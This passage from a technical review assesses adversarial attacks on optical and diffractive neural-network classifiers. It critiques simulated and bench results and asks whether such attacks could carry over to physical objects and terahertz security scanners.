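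Recent work on the robustness of optical networks mostly concerns random faults. *ReDON* (2026) adds a nonlinear element to a diffractive network. With its layers randomly shifted, a five-layer version classified clothing images with 92.6% accuracy for half-pixel shifts and 88.2% for two-pixel shifts. *Restricted Modulation Freedom Enhances Noise Robustness in Coherent Diffractive Optical Networks* (2026) finds that a network with fewer options for altering the light can be more robust to noise, because it passes on more of the clean signal relative to the noise. These results are useful to an engineer concerned about vibration or a noisy detector, but they give little indication of how a network would respond to an adversarial input.

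Goodfellow and colleagues tested a gradient-sign step on an ordinary digital classifier, a linear model that told 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range (ε = 0.25) raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because the model's output depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, no other attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can be more effective against it. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

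### Extending the step to a complex field

An optical input has two real numbers at each point. Write the field there as U = a + ib. The loss is still a single real number, with one derivative for each part, and it is convenient to combine them as

G = ∂J/∂a + i·∂J/∂b.

For a small complex change δ, the loss rises by about Σⱼ Re(Gⱼ*δⱼ), where * denotes the complex conjugate. The best step depends on what the budget limits:

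- If it limits the real and imaginary parts separately, the best step is δ = ε·[sign(Re G) + i·sign(Im G)]. This is the complex fast gradient sign method, or C-FGSM.
- If it limits the overall size |δ| at each point, the best step is δ = ε·G/|G|.
- If it limits the phase and forbids any change of amplitude, the best step shifts φ by ε·sign(∂J/∂φ), where ∂J/∂φ = Im(G·U*).

ε therefore has three different meanings. Under C-FGSM, the field at a point can change by up to √2·ε, which is 41% more than a limit of ε on |δ| would allow.

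In a diffractive network the gradient has a physical interpretation. From the formula for S_c,

G = 2·Σ_c (∂J/∂S_c)·M†E_cM·U₀.

Each term, read from right to left, describes sending the input forward through the layers, keeping only the light that lands on detector region c, and sending that light backwards to the input plane. The attacker simulates these steps on a computer for every class and adds the results, weighting each by how strongly the loss responds to that class's score. The sum shows where and in which direction the input field should change. This is a white-box attack because the simulation requires the value of every mask.

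Chen and colleagues had to adapt the step to a display that gave each input pixel only two values, 0.0316 for dark and −1 for bright. Both values are real numbers, so they used only the real part of the gradient, and its sign decided which pixels to flip. They protected the digit's strokes so that people could still read it. A flipped pixel changes by about the full range, so the attack is limited by which pixels may change rather than by the usual small limit on the size of the change.

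### Two waves and two detectors

The smallest possible example shows why phase is worth attacking. Two waves of amplitude 1, U₁ = 1 and U₂ = exp(iφ), meet at a half-silvered mirror. One detector behind it receives (U₁ + U₂)/√2 and the other receives (U₁ − U₂)/√2, so they read

1 + cos φ and 1 − cos φ.

The first detector represents class A and the second represents class B. With a phase difference of 80 degrees, the detectors read 1.174 and 0.826, so the answer is A. At 100 degrees, the readings swap to 0.826 and 1.174, and the answer becomes B. Neither wave's amplitude has changed, so a camera measuring the power of either wave on its own would record the same value in both cases.

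The gradient-sign method finds this change automatically. The lead of A over B is 2·cos φ, which is 0.347 at 80 degrees. Its derivative there is −2·sin φ, or −1.97 per radian, so the attacker increases φ to reduce the lead. Dividing the lead by the size of the slope predicts that the answer will flip after 10.1 degrees. It flips after 10, so the straight-line approximation is very good over this distance. If the attacker can alter both waves, shifting each by just over 5 degrees in opposite directions is enough. A real input field has thousands of such waves, and each can contribute a little to the change.

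The approximation fails over longer distances. Suppose the budget is 200 degrees and the attacker uses all of it in one step, as the gradient-sign method prescribes. The phase difference becomes 280 degrees, the readings return to 1.174 and 0.826, and the answer is A again. The step overshot 180 degrees, where the readings are 0 and 2. The attacker could have reached that point within the budget by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

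### Li and Yu's attack on a digit classifier

Li and Yu applied C-FGSM to a diffractive network with three layers of 200 × 200 points. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, used each pixel's brightness as the real part of the field and set the imaginary part to zero. Without an attack, the network classified 95.4% of the digits correctly.

They tried three attacks. The amplitude attack used only the real part of the step, the phase attack used only the imaginary part, and the complex attack used both. After each step, they clipped the real part to between 0 and 1 to match the range of the light source, and the imaginary part to between 0 and π to match the range of their spatial light modulator. This modulator is a device that sets the amplitude or phase of light at each pixel.

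Small perturbation budgets reduced accuracy to 20% or less, while guessing among ten digits would give 10%. At ε = 0.1, each of the three attack modes had already lowered accuracy by about 75 percentage points. The complex attack worked best and the phase attack worst. Li and Yu attribute the difference to the digit images, whose original phase is zero everywhere and so carries no information about the class.

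The drop is large and the attack takes little computation, so the paper is good evidence that computing with light gives a diffractive network of this kind no special protection. The result applies to a modelled input field that the attacker could set point by point. The paper suggests that such inputs could be made physically, but does not test this.

### Amplitude and phase are not the real and imaginary parts

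Li and Yu treat amplitude as the real part of the field and phase as the imaginary part, but amplitude and phase are polar coordinates, whereas the real and imaginary parts are Cartesian. For U = a + ib, the amplitude is √(a² + b²) and the phase is the angle whose tangent is b/a.

At a fully bright point, adding a small amount to the imaginary part of the field is nearly the same as changing its phase. Changing the field from 1 to 1 + 0.1i turns the phase by 5.7 degrees and raises the amplitude by only 0.5%. At a dark point, the same step changes the field from 0 to 0.1i, which creates light. A true phase change cannot do this, since zero multiplied by exp(iφ) is still zero. Most of a digit image is dark background, so a "phase attack" that adds to the imaginary part can alter many points that a true phase change could not.

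The added light is faint but can still affect the detector's reading, because the waves' amplitudes add before the detector measures intensity, which is the square of the combined amplitude. A wave of amplitude 0.1 carries a hundredth of the power of a wave of amplitude 1, but when the two meet, the combined intensity can be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.21, depending on their phases.

With large budgets, the two descriptions give very different results. Adding π to the imaginary part of a bright point with value 1 gives 1 + πi, which has an amplitude of about 3.3 and nearly eleven times the maximum power that clipping the real part was meant to allow. A true phase shift of π would turn 1 into −1 and leave the power unchanged.

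Li and Yu's upper limit of π makes sense only if the second number is an angle, but they describe the input as a complex number with a zero imaginary part, which suggests that the second number is the imaginary part. If their program treated it as an angle, the phase attack changed only the phase, and only on the strokes. If not, the attack changed amplitude as well. The reported ranking of the three modes therefore gives little guidance on whether phase or amplitude is the more dangerous channel. Calculating ∂J/∂A and ∂J/∂φ separately, with a budget in the proper units for each, would settle the question for a given network.

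### Why accuracy rose again

Accuracy in the complex mode began to climb once ε reached about 0.25. The same happened above roughly 0.3 in the amplitude mode and 0.5 in the phase mode. Li and Yu give these accuracies for large budgets:

| Mode | ε = 1.0 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 | ε = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 60.8% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| Amplitude | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Phase | 28.0% | 51.3% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

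An optimal attack could not produce these numbers. The budget is a maximum, so an attacker who may change each point by up to 4.0 may also change it by only 0.2. The inputs that reduced accuracy to 20% are still allowed at every larger budget, so the true worst-case accuracy at ε = 4.0 is at most 20%.

Comparing the three modes reveals the same problem. The phase attack is a special case of the complex attack in which the real part stays unchanged. At ε = 1.0 the phase attack leaves an accuracy of 28.0%, so the best complex attack must leave 28.0% or lower, less than half the 60.8% reported. An amplitude budget of 1.0 even allows the attacker to replace the picture with that of a different digit, so 50.4% cannot be the lowest accuracy the budget permits, although such a replacement would no longer be an adversarial example in any useful sense.

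*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists this pattern among the symptoms of an attack that is not working properly, because success should rise with the allowed change and reach 100% when there is no limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends the same check. It adds that the fast gradient sign method was never intended as a strong test of robustness and that nobody should use it as the only one. Both papers mainly concern defences that make attacks fail, but Li and Yu's network had no defence, so the fault here lies with the attack alone.

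Li and Yu attribute the rise to clipping, which cuts off more of the intended change as the budget grows, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In a two-class linear classifier, a clipped gradient-sign step is still the best attack, because every pixel moves as far as it is allowed in the harmful direction, and a larger budget never helps the classifier. An optical network behaves differently because of the squaring at the detector. In the exact formula for S_c, the term that the gradient accounts for grows with ε, while the term that it ignores grows with ε². Once the ignored term dominates, the gradient no longer reliably predicts the effect of a full step, as happened with the two waves at 280 degrees, where nothing was clipped.

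The error also affects the figures at small budgets, where it can only make the network's accuracy look too high, because a better attack might succeed on inputs where this one failed. Li and Yu's 20% is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best attack of the same size.

### Repeated steps

The usual remedy is to take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing the input back within the budget if it falls outside. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to start with attacks of this type and check that they do better than a single-step attack.

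An early attack on another type of optical network also used repeated steps, but with a different aim. Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, worked with a mesh of interferometers, devices that split light between two paths and recombine it. The mesh multiplied the 784 pixel values of a digit by a matrix of trained weights, and the largest of ten outputs named the class. It classified 91.3% of test digits correctly. For a digit of class k whose runner-up was class l, the attack sought an altered image x′ that lowered the output for k, raised the output for l and stayed close to the original image x. As a single quantity to minimise, this is

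y_k − y_l + γ·‖x′ − x‖²,

where y_k and y_l are the two outputs for x′ and γ sets the penalty for changing the image. (The formula printed in the paper has k and l exchanged, contrary to the accompanying text.) After 300 steps, 84% of 200 digits that the network had classified correctly were misclassified.

For this network the repetition was unnecessary. The outputs are weighted sums of the pixels, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

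x′ = x + (w_l − w_k) / (2γ),

where w_k and w_l are the weights for the two classes. Every digit with the same k and l receives the same change. Whether the attack succeeds depends only on whether that fixed change is large enough to overcome the network's original preference for k, so a smaller γ would have fooled the network more often. The 16% of digits that survived thus reflect the chosen penalty, and the result cannot be ranked against Li and Yu's, which used a fixed budget per point.

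### How far digits are from a scan

MNIST is an easy test. The digits are centred, isolated and almost purely black and white, and Jiao's network classified over 90% of them correctly using only a weighted sum. Li and Yu's model also gives them a uniform phase of zero, which is a natural starting point for the phase budget. A wave scattered by a clothed person has no uniform phase. At a wavelength of 1 millimetre, a patch of skin a quarter of a millimetre further away reflects the wave back half a cycle later, so breathing alone scrambles the phase pattern. A shift of 0.1 radians would disappear in that variation, and a classifier trained on such waves would have to tolerate much of it.

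Li and Yu counted any wrong digit as a success, but a smuggler needs the system to mistake a threat for something harmless. Forcing a specific wrong answer is harder when there are many classes. When Jiao and colleagues tried to turn each digit into each of the nine others, their success rate fell to 61.87%, even though they had halved the penalty on changing the image. A scanner that only decides between "threat" and "no threat" lacks this protection because every error on a threat is the one the smuggler wants.

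Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails under a per-pixel budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That is plausible when the realistic attacker has at least as much freedom as the budget gives. But someone who can alter only an object in the scene has far less freedom than Li and Yu's attacker, who could set 40,000 points of the field independently, each to a value calculated for one digit in one exact position.

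## What happened when adversarial inputs were tried on optical hardware?

Li and Yu computed their attack for a model of an optical network and did not try it on a real one. In 2022, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Utah, built a diffractive network from panels that a computer can reset. They computed adversarial images for it and tested some of them on the physical network. This experiment remains the main physical evidence on whether such inputs fool an optical classifier. It is smaller than a reader would guess from the headline numbers.

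### A network made of liquid-crystal panels

A green laser beam about 4 millimetres wide passes through four liquid-crystal panels and lands on a camera. The panels are spatial light modulators with pixels 36 micrometres wide, placed 28 centimetres apart. The first panel displays the input picture on 100 × 100 pixels. The other three are the trainable layers, and each of their pixels can take one of 256 grey levels. The camera image has one marked region per class, and the brightest region marks the predicted class.

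In panels of this type, a voltage turns the liquid-crystal molecules, which changes both the brightness and the phase of the transmitted light, so the designer can't set them independently. The team therefore measured how the panels responded at each grey level. They used a photodiode to record the transmitted power. For the phase of the trainable layers, they sent the beam through two narrow slits, held the half of the panel behind one slit at level 0, varied the other half, and measured how far the interference fringes moved.

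Training then had to pick one of 256 measured settings for each pixel. Picking from a list gives no gradient, because a choice between level 17 and level 18 has no in-between to differentiate. The team used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice during training with a set of weights over all the levels:

w_v = exp((log θ_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_u exp((log θ_u + g_u)/τ).

Here θ_v is the trainable probability of level v, g_v is a random number and τ is a "temperature". A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one level. The weights vary smoothly with θ, so backpropagation works. The simulated light still always passes through a setting the real panel has.

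*Bridging Light with Deep Learning* (Li, 2025), a dissertation by the joint first author of the Utah paper, reports simulations without this precaution, using 8 to 16 available levels. One standard method chose levels without accounting for what the device could do, and moving them to the nearest real setting reduced accuracy by more than 27%.

### Why the propagation model had to match the bench

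Chen and colleagues' first propagation model predicted a bright spot that did not appear in the bench experiment. They offer two explanations. One is that the Fourier method treats the simulated area as if it repeated endlessly, so light that should leave on one side comes back in on the other.

The other explanation is that the model treated each pixel as a source with a single phase, although a pixel is about 68 wavelengths wide. For light that lands a sideways distance X away on the next panel, the phase varies across a pixel of width p by

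2πXp / (λz),

where λ is the wavelength and z the distance between panels. With the Utah dimensions, the variation reaches a full cycle at X = 4.1 millimetres, or about 115 pixels. Contributions from different parts of the pixel then cancel, but the simple model still counts them in full. The active area of each trainable layer is 260 pixels wide, so many pairs of pixels lie that far apart.

The team's second model integrated the phase across each pixel. When they ran the masks trained with the first model through the second, the predicted spot blurred out of view, much as it had in the physical experiment. Retraining with the second model made the calculations agree with the measurements. The team also had to align the panels to within a few pixels and add an 80-pixel border to each trainable layer to catch light from the edges of the picture. The attack needed the second model too, because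 its gradient passes backwards through the same simulated optics.

The team couldn't directly measure the phase difference between bright and dark pixels on the input panel, so they compared simulated patterns with real ones. Any value from about 0.6π to π matched, and they chose π for simplicity. They found that the network's patterns hardly depended on the choice, which is plausible because a dark pixel's amplitude is only about 3% of a bright one's.

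### Measured accuracy, simulated attacks

Without an attack, the network classified three handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, both in calculation and in the physical experiment. The paper's text gives the digits as 0, 1 and 7, but a figure caption gives 1, 2 and 7, as does *Diffractive Optical Neural Networks*, a review chapter by Lou and Gao from the same laboratory.

The team attacked with their complex-valued version of the gradient-sign method. The results below include one digit set (6, 7 and 9) that appears only in the dissertation.

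| Classes | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 8 | 95% | 41% |
| 1, 2, 7 | 98% | 44% |
| 3, 4, 5 | 93% | 49% |
| 6, 7, 9 | 95% | 60% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 98% | 63% |
| Trousers, pullovers, sneakers | 97% | 72% |
| 0, 5, 9 | 97% | 77% |
| 0, 3, 7 | 98% | 81% |

These numbers come from simulation. They are easy to mistake for measurements in the original paper because the figure showing the first results on digits and clothing is headed "Experimental demonstration", and the abstract of the journal version, *Physics‐Aware Machine Learning and Adversarial Attack*, mentions "experimental verification" of the attacks. Li's dissertation is clearer because it presents the falls from 98% to 44% and from 97% to 72% as "emulation results" under the heading of numerical evaluation, and its separate part on the physical test shows only representative images. The 95% accuracy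 was therefore measured without an attack, and there is no measured accuracy under attack to compare it with.

An attack can in principle make every answer wrong, pushing accuracy below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three classes. With the digits 1, 2 and 7, the network stayed above 33% partly because it still classified altered 2s correctly, while it tended to misclassify altered 1s and 7s as 2s. If the classes are equally common and the network classified every 2 correctly, an overall accuracy of 44% means that it also classified about one in six of the 1s and 7s correctly. In the clothing set, accuracy fell substantially only for sneakers. If they account for the whole 25-point loss in overall accuracy, the network's accuracy on sneakers fell by about 75 points.

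The 2s may have resisted the attack because it could only brighten the dark background and had to leave the bright strokes untouched. Adding light can make a 1 look more like a 2, but turning a 2 into a 1 would require removing parts of it. The attack also took only one step, and a stronger one might defeat the 2s. Its results can't be ranked against Li and Yu's because it had no comparable budget.

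### What the bench showed

The attack worked on the real apparatus for the digits that the team displayed. An altered 1 and an altered 7 each sent most of their light to the region for 2, as the simulation had predicted, and a 2 was still classified as a 2. Accidental device error is unlikely to explain this, because the apparatus classified 95% of ordinary digits correctly and these errors went to the predicted class. The examples show that a computed input can fool a real optical classifier, but not how often, since the team selected them as illustrations.

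Results for clothing images were mixed. In simulation, an altered image of a sneaker was classified as a pullover. On the optical hardware, the sneaker region's share of the light clearly fell, but that region sometimes still received the most light, in which case the classification stayed correct. The dissertation shows a different example, an altered image of trousers that was classified as a pullover both in simulation and on the hardware.

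Chen and colleagues blame binary inputs and weak light. The input panel has only two levels, so the team turned every pixel above half of full brightness white and every other pixel black. A digit loses little because it is already nearly black and white, but a photograph of a shoe loses its shading and some of its outline, which leaves the network with less information even before an attack.

Binary inputs also made the attack easier to carry out physically, because the panel needed only two settings, both of which the team had characterised. An attack that changes brightness by a tenth would need accurate intermediate levels from a panel whose phase changes along with its brightness. The success with digits is therefore no evidence that the bench could have reproduced the kind of subtle attack that Li and Yu simulated.

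The weak light is a little puzzling, because an attack that only turns dark pixels bright lets more light in. A likely explanation is that scattered bright pixels spread their light over wide angles, so less of it reaches the marked regions. Weak signals leave the answer more exposed to stray light and camera noise. Suppose the three regions should read S₁, S₂ and S₃, and stray light adds the same amount b to each. Region c's share becomes

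(S_c + b) / (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + 3b),

which moves closer to one third as b grows. The lead shrinks, but the order of the regions stays the same. Uniform stray light could thus explain why the attack looked weaker on the bench, but not why the original class still won. For that, the stray light must have been uneven, or noise or a remaining error in the model must have tipped the balance.

### Do optical networks fail differently from electronic ones?

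For comparison, Chen and colleagues attacked two electronic networks with similar gradient-sign methods. One was fully connected, with a hidden layer of 128 units, and the other was convolutional, which means it scans an image with small trained filters. On the digits 1, 2 and 7, the fully connected network tended to classify altered images as 2, and the convolutional network as 1. The team describes the optical network's behaviour as distinctly different from both and suggests that diffraction is the cause.

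The evidence for this is thin. In the main attack, which used pictures of 100 × 100 pixels, both the optical and the fully connected network's errors went towards 2, so any difference between them must lie in the proportions or in the picture size used for the comparison. The paper gives that size as 260 × 260 pixels, but the dissertation gives it as 100 × 100. With three classes, there are also only two possible wrong answers for each picture. The favoured class could change if the same network were trained again from a different random start, so each type of network would have to be trained repeatedly to distinguish an effect of the optics from chance.

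The direction of the errors also doesn't show which network is more robust. A fair ranking would need networks with the same accuracy on clean images, the same attack budget, the best available attack on each network, and more than three classes. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has nine options in a ten-class problem but only two in a three-class problem, so the three-class test probably makes each network look more robust than it would be on all ten digits.

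Comparing optical and electronic networks also depends on which electronic network is chosen. In *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the optical part of a system with standard digital modules until one matches its performance, and only then comparing speed or energy. None of the 16 recent papers they examined had made such a replacement for the optical part alone. They write about computing performance, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. The natural electronic comparison for a stack of masks is a program that does the same matrix multiplication and squaring. The Utah simulation is such a program, so its fall from 98% to 44% is already a result for a digital network of that form, to which optical hardware adds its own imperfections.

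### An interferometer mesh that existed only in calculation

The attack by Jiao and colleagues on a mesh of interferometers also dates from 2022. Although its title refers to an optical neural network, the paper reports only calculated success rates and describes no chip, laser or measured output.

The design uses a block of 16 interferometers to multiply four inputs by any 4 × 4 matrix. To find the settings, the designer splits the matrix into three factors, two that mix the signals and one that scales them, and assigns each factor to a part of the block. The classifier needs one weight for each pixel in each class. With 784 pixels and ten classes, that makes 7,840 weights, or 490 such matrices. One block handles the matrices in turn, with new phase settings each time, and the system adds up the partial results.

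Jiao and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 images and tested it on another 10,000. Besides the digits, they used pictures of clothing, which it classified with 83.5% accuracy. The attack made it misclassify 88% of 200 clothing images that it had classified correctly, compared with 84% for digits. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, its success rate for clothing was 50%.

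A physical version would also have to cope with measurement error, which accumulates because each class score is the sum of 196 separate readings. If the errors are random and independent, the error in the sum is typically 14 times as large as in one reading. If every reading is off by the same amount in the same direction, it is 196 times as large. The calculation doesn't show whether the altered images would still be misclassified, which depends on how these errors compare with the lead that the attack gave to the wrong class.

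### The gap between simulated and measured optics

The Utah group's measured accuracy matched its calculated accuracy exactly, at 95%, which is unusual. Lou and Gao list several optical classifiers whose measured accuracy fell short of the calculation. A visible-light network with five etched layers dropped from 91.57% to 84%. A terahertz network that assigned each digit its own wavelength dropped from over 95% to 88%, measured on 50 images. A photonic chip dropped only from 92.6% to 91.4%. The causes they discuss include reflections between layers and interactions between neighbouring pixels, both of which the standard model omits. The reflections hardly matter for 3D-printed plastic at terahertz frequencies, but they can do substantial harm in materials that bend light more strongly.

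Newer devices also perform worse on the bench than in simulation. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training*, report a digit classifier with 95% accuracy in simulation and 85% on the bench. Bench accuracy rose to 92% after they measured their light modulator's phase errors and included them in the model. Shifting the detection region, which was about 137 micrometres across, by a tenth of its diameter brought accuracy below 80%.

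Misalignment can change a network's answer even without an attacker. In *Misalignment Resilient Diffractive Optical Networks* (2020), researchers moved one layer of a terahertz network to 12 wrong positions for each of six objects. The network misclassified the object in 23 of the 72 measurements. A second network, trained with random shifts, did so in two.

Device errors complicate any physical test of an attack. If a device misreads 15% of ordinary inputs, some of the altered inputs it misreads would have been misread without the alteration. Device errors can also make an attack fail, because an image that barely crosses the boundary between two classes in simulation may not cross it on the physical device. An experimenter therefore needs to measure each image on the device with and without the change, and compare both readings with the simulation.

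Researchers have measured the success of adversarial attacks on another kind of unconventional computer. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes attacks on classifiers running on an IBM quantum processor. Without an attack, the processor and its simulator agreed on 94% of the labels for one of the classifiers. In the main experiment, the processor correctly classified all 50 unaltered samples of malicious traffic, so its errors on the altered versions came from the alterations. The simulated success rates fell within the confidence intervals of the measured ones. With 50 samples, those intervals can extend about 14 percentage points either way, so a moderate drop in success on the hardware could have gone unnoticed. Still, the experiment produced a measured success rate, which the optical one did not.

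Published work from 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no comparable measurement for an optical classifier. The closest work is *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (Ghapandar Kashani, Chen and Ozcan, 2026), which describes a system for detecting faked videos. A digital network turns each video into a phase pattern, which a light modulator and free-space optics then process. In bench tests, the system identified real and fake videos with an average accuracy of 97.79%, and the researchers report resilience to black-box attacks. It remains unclear how the system would fare against a white-box attack like the one in Utah, and its digital front end makes it a different target from an all-optical network.

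Other recent tests use disturbances that were not designed to cause errors. *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* (2025) reports that classification on physical chips was robust to changes in the phase of the input light, mainly because the result depended on the strongest intensities. *Photonic AI* (2026) distinguishes robustness in simulation from robustness in experiments and leaves physical testing to later work.

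*Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports that a deliberate search on a simulated wave-based network found larger errors than tests on randomly varied devices had suggested. The same could well be true of inputs, because random changes to an input mostly cancel out.

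## Has anyone made an adversarial object for a screening system, and do laboratory results carry over?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a manufactured adversarial object on a terahertz screening system. For optical classifiers, the best physical evidence is still the Utah experiment, in which Chen and colleagues displayed computed patterns on a liquid-crystal panel they controlled. Research on other sensors, especially ordinary cameras, has gone further. Some manufactured objects fool camera software, but the attacks tend to succeed less often on commercial products than in the published results.

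### A ladder of evidence

Researchers use the term "physical attack" for experiments that have little in common. Sorting them by how much of a real screening situation they include makes it easier to see which conclusions each one supports.

| Evidence | What happens | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated input | Researchers change the numbers that enter a model of the sensor or classifier | Whether anything physical could produce those numbers |
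| Pattern on a modulator | Researchers display the computed input on a device that sets the light point by point | Whether an object could do the same without the device |
| Manufactured object in a laboratory | Researchers make a thing and place it in front of a sensor they control | Whether it works on a system whose design they do not know |
| Object against a commercial scanner | Researchers put the object through equipment of the kind in service | Whether it works at a checkpoint, with its staff and other layers of security |
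| Incident in use | Somebody uses such an object to get a real item through | How often this happens |

Each row removes an advantage that experimenters had in the row above, so an attack that works in one row may fail in the next. Some experiments fall between rows, such as those where researchers measure real signals and then run the attack on a computer.

### How far the terahertz work has got

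Li and Yu only simulated their attack, although their paper's title refers to physical attacks and its abstract calls the altered inputs "physically feasible". That phrase means only that they clipped the inputs to the range their equipment could display. They suggest at the end of the paper that someone could make such inputs as physical objects, but leave this to future work.

Both of them then took part in the Utah experiment, but nobody seems to have since replaced the modulator with a manufactured object. Searches of preprints, the biomedical index PubMed, the web and the news in December 2026 found no later report of a manufactured adversarial object tested on a terahertz sensor.

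This absence is fairly weak evidence that such an object is impossible. The experiment requires a terahertz laboratory and experience with adversarial attacks, and few groups have both. A public search would also miss confidential tests by governments or manufacturers.

The absence of physical adversarial objects for digit classifiers may be due more to a lack of interest than to any physical barrier. The team that built the first printed terahertz classifier in 2018 made its test digits as solid objects and placed them in the beam. Doing the same with altered digits would show whether adversarial objects can be fabricated for the easiest possible target. It would show very little about whether they would work against a screening system, because the experimenters would know every layer of the classifier and hold each object in a fixed position.

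### Objects that fool ordinary cameras

Early research on adversarial examples assumed that the attacker could feed data straight into the classifier. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2016) instead photographed adversarial images with a phone and gave the photos to a standard image classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction of them.

A year later, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) described 3D-printed adversarial objects. A standard classifier assigned them to a wrong class chosen in advance, from various angles and under different lighting. The objects were made with cheap commercial printing, but these were still laboratory results, since the researchers knew the classifier and did not test a product.

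By 2024 the literature had grown to more than a hundred studies, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, reviewed in successive versions of a survey. They trace the difference between digital and physical attacks to two extra steps. Somebody has to manufacture the computed pattern, and a sensor then has to capture it again. In slightly adapted notation, the classifier receives

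x + C(M(δ), c),

where δ is the computed change, M is manufacture, C is capture by the sensor and c stands for the conditions at that moment, such as lighting, distance and viewing angle. An attack on a digital image adds δ itself. Both M and C lose part of the pattern, and the attacker does not choose c.

As a result, most physical attacks on cameras no longer keep perturbations within a small limit. Wang and colleagues describe physical changes as perceptible but not conspicuous, a much looser standard than a limit of ε on every pixel. A simulation that succeeds with a small ε, like Li and Yu's, therefore tests a kind of change that physical attacks on cameras have mostly stopped using.

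The plus sign in the formula also needs care when the sensor uses coherent waves. The wave from an object in a coherent beam interferes with the waves from its surroundings, so the object's effect depends on the background, whereas a sticker on a road sign changes only its own patch of a photograph. The object's maker would therefore need to know the background as well as the sensor.

In a newer survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) focus more on the whole system than on the adversarial pattern. They argue that fooling a detector in a single video frame reveals little about a deployed system, which may follow a person over many frames and recover from a momentary miss. They also report that an attack's physical performance depends heavily on the camera and the distance, and that success with one camera at one distance cannot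 support strong claims about real use. When the system also has a thermal camera, tests with visible light alone can overstate or understate the practical risk.

Their emphasis on time applies only partly to body scanners. In a conventional scanner, a passenger holds a set pose for a single scan, so there are no later frames in which the software might detect what it missed. The fixed pose also removes some of the variation that makes attacks on street cameras fail. On the other hand, a screening alarm leads to a search by an officer, while a surveillance camera's missed detection may never be noticed.

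### What happened on commercial products

The best evidence on whether laboratory results carry over comes from cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes tests of published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial vehicles. The attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 tests (6.67%), compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

With only 30 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 22% if the tests were independent. They were not fully independent, because they shared cars and attack methods. Even so, the top of that interval is less than half the rate that the original papers reported.

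The researchers point to memory as a likely cause. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it commonly stores the result until the car has passed the place where the sign applies. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must then prevent recognition during the whole approach. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames and the camera takes 20 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all of them would be

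0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance would be higher than 12%, but still well below the 90% that a frame-by-frame test would give.

The low average should not reassure the owner of any particular system, because the successes were concentrated. An existing attack could work every time against a certain function of a certain commercial system. A screening authority buys one or two models of scanner and runs them everywhere, so it needs to know how vulnerable those models are, and a market-wide average is of little use to it.

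Other research on driving has similarly mixed results. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but did not affect the complete driving system. It also cites patches on the road surface that made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane. Other components can compensate for an error or pass it on, so the attacked component's error rate does not show whether the whole system will fail.

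Printed ballots offer a cleaner comparison, because paper is flat and a scanner holds it at a fixed distance. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compares attacks on digital ballot images with the same attacks after printing and scanning. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel, as most optical simulations do, were among the most effective on digital images, but they were not the most effective on paper for any of the four classifiers. The attacks whose patterns survived printing most faithfully did not tend to succeed more often. Simulations may therefore be a poor guide to physical risk, since even the ranking of the attacks changed under conditions far gentler than those at a checkpoint.

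*Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) describes a project that tested 31 million patterns meant to disrupt surveillance software. The results were promising, but even with that many patterns, significant gaps remained between simulation and real-world use.

### Why the steps are hard for a terahertz system

Attacks on cameras have to work despite unknown software, changing views and imperfect manufacture. All of these problems would affect an object meant for a terahertz sensor, usually more severely, and the object might also have to work over a wide band of wavelengths.

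**Unknown model.** Manufacturers do not publish the software in their scanners, and they replace it from time to time, as in the American update of 2023. An outsider would therefore be limited to a black-box attack. The traffic-sign tests suggest that such attacks often fail even against cars, which anyone can buy and examine. An attacker would also get little feedback at a checkpoint, because each attempt yields one answer and a wrong guess leads to a search.

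**Pose and distance.** A coherent sensor responds to very small movements. At a wavelength of 1 millimetre, moving a reflecting object by 8 micrometres, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair, changes the phase by 0.1 radians. Movement of the whole scene matters less because a phase shift common to all the waves mostly cancels, but an object on a body moves relative to that body. Tilting a 10-centimetre-wide object by one degree moves its edge by nearly 0.9 millimetres relative to its centre, which shifts the phase at the edge by almost two cycles.

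These figures do not apply to passive imagers, which make up most terahertz systems in routine use. Passive imagers record the power of heat radiation, whose phase is already random, so the phase attacks in the optical papers have no counterpart there. The work on diffractive networks is therefore of limited use for assessing passive imagers, whose software may still be vulnerable to other kinds of change.

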